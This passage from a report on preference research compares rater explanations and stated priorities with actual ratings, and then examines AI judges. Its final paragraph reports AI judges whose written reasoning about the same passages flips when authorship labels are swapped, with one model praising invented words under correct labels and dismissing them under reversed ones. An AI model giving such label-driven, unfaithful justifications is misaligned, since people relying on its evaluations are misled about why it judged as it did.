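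Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method had found without using the explanations. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation matched at least one feature active for that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This is some evidence that the explanations describe real differences between the answers. It is weaker evidence that those differences influenced the raters' choices, because people who invented a reason while looking at the two answers would probably mention a real difference too.

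The general priorities people state also don't fully match their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what participants said they valued in AI answers with how they rated them. Ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the survey hadn't asked about. The position of an answer and the model that wrote it accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding seven measures of the text raised this to 22.6%, while adding the features that the survey had left out raised it to 23.1%. Participants may still have been right about themselves, since someone who values thoroughness may rate long answers highly because they are thorough, without ever thinking of length as a priority.

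Asking an AI judge for its reasons raises the same difficulty. The people in Haverals and Martin's experiment gave no reasons, but the AI judges did, and the researchers compared what each judge wrote about the same two passages before and after they swapped the labels. When a judge discussed both times how well the passages followed the rules of the exercise, its argument favoured a different passage after the swap in 30.1% of cases. One model praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction story when the labels were correct, but dismissed the same words as excessive when the labels were reversed.
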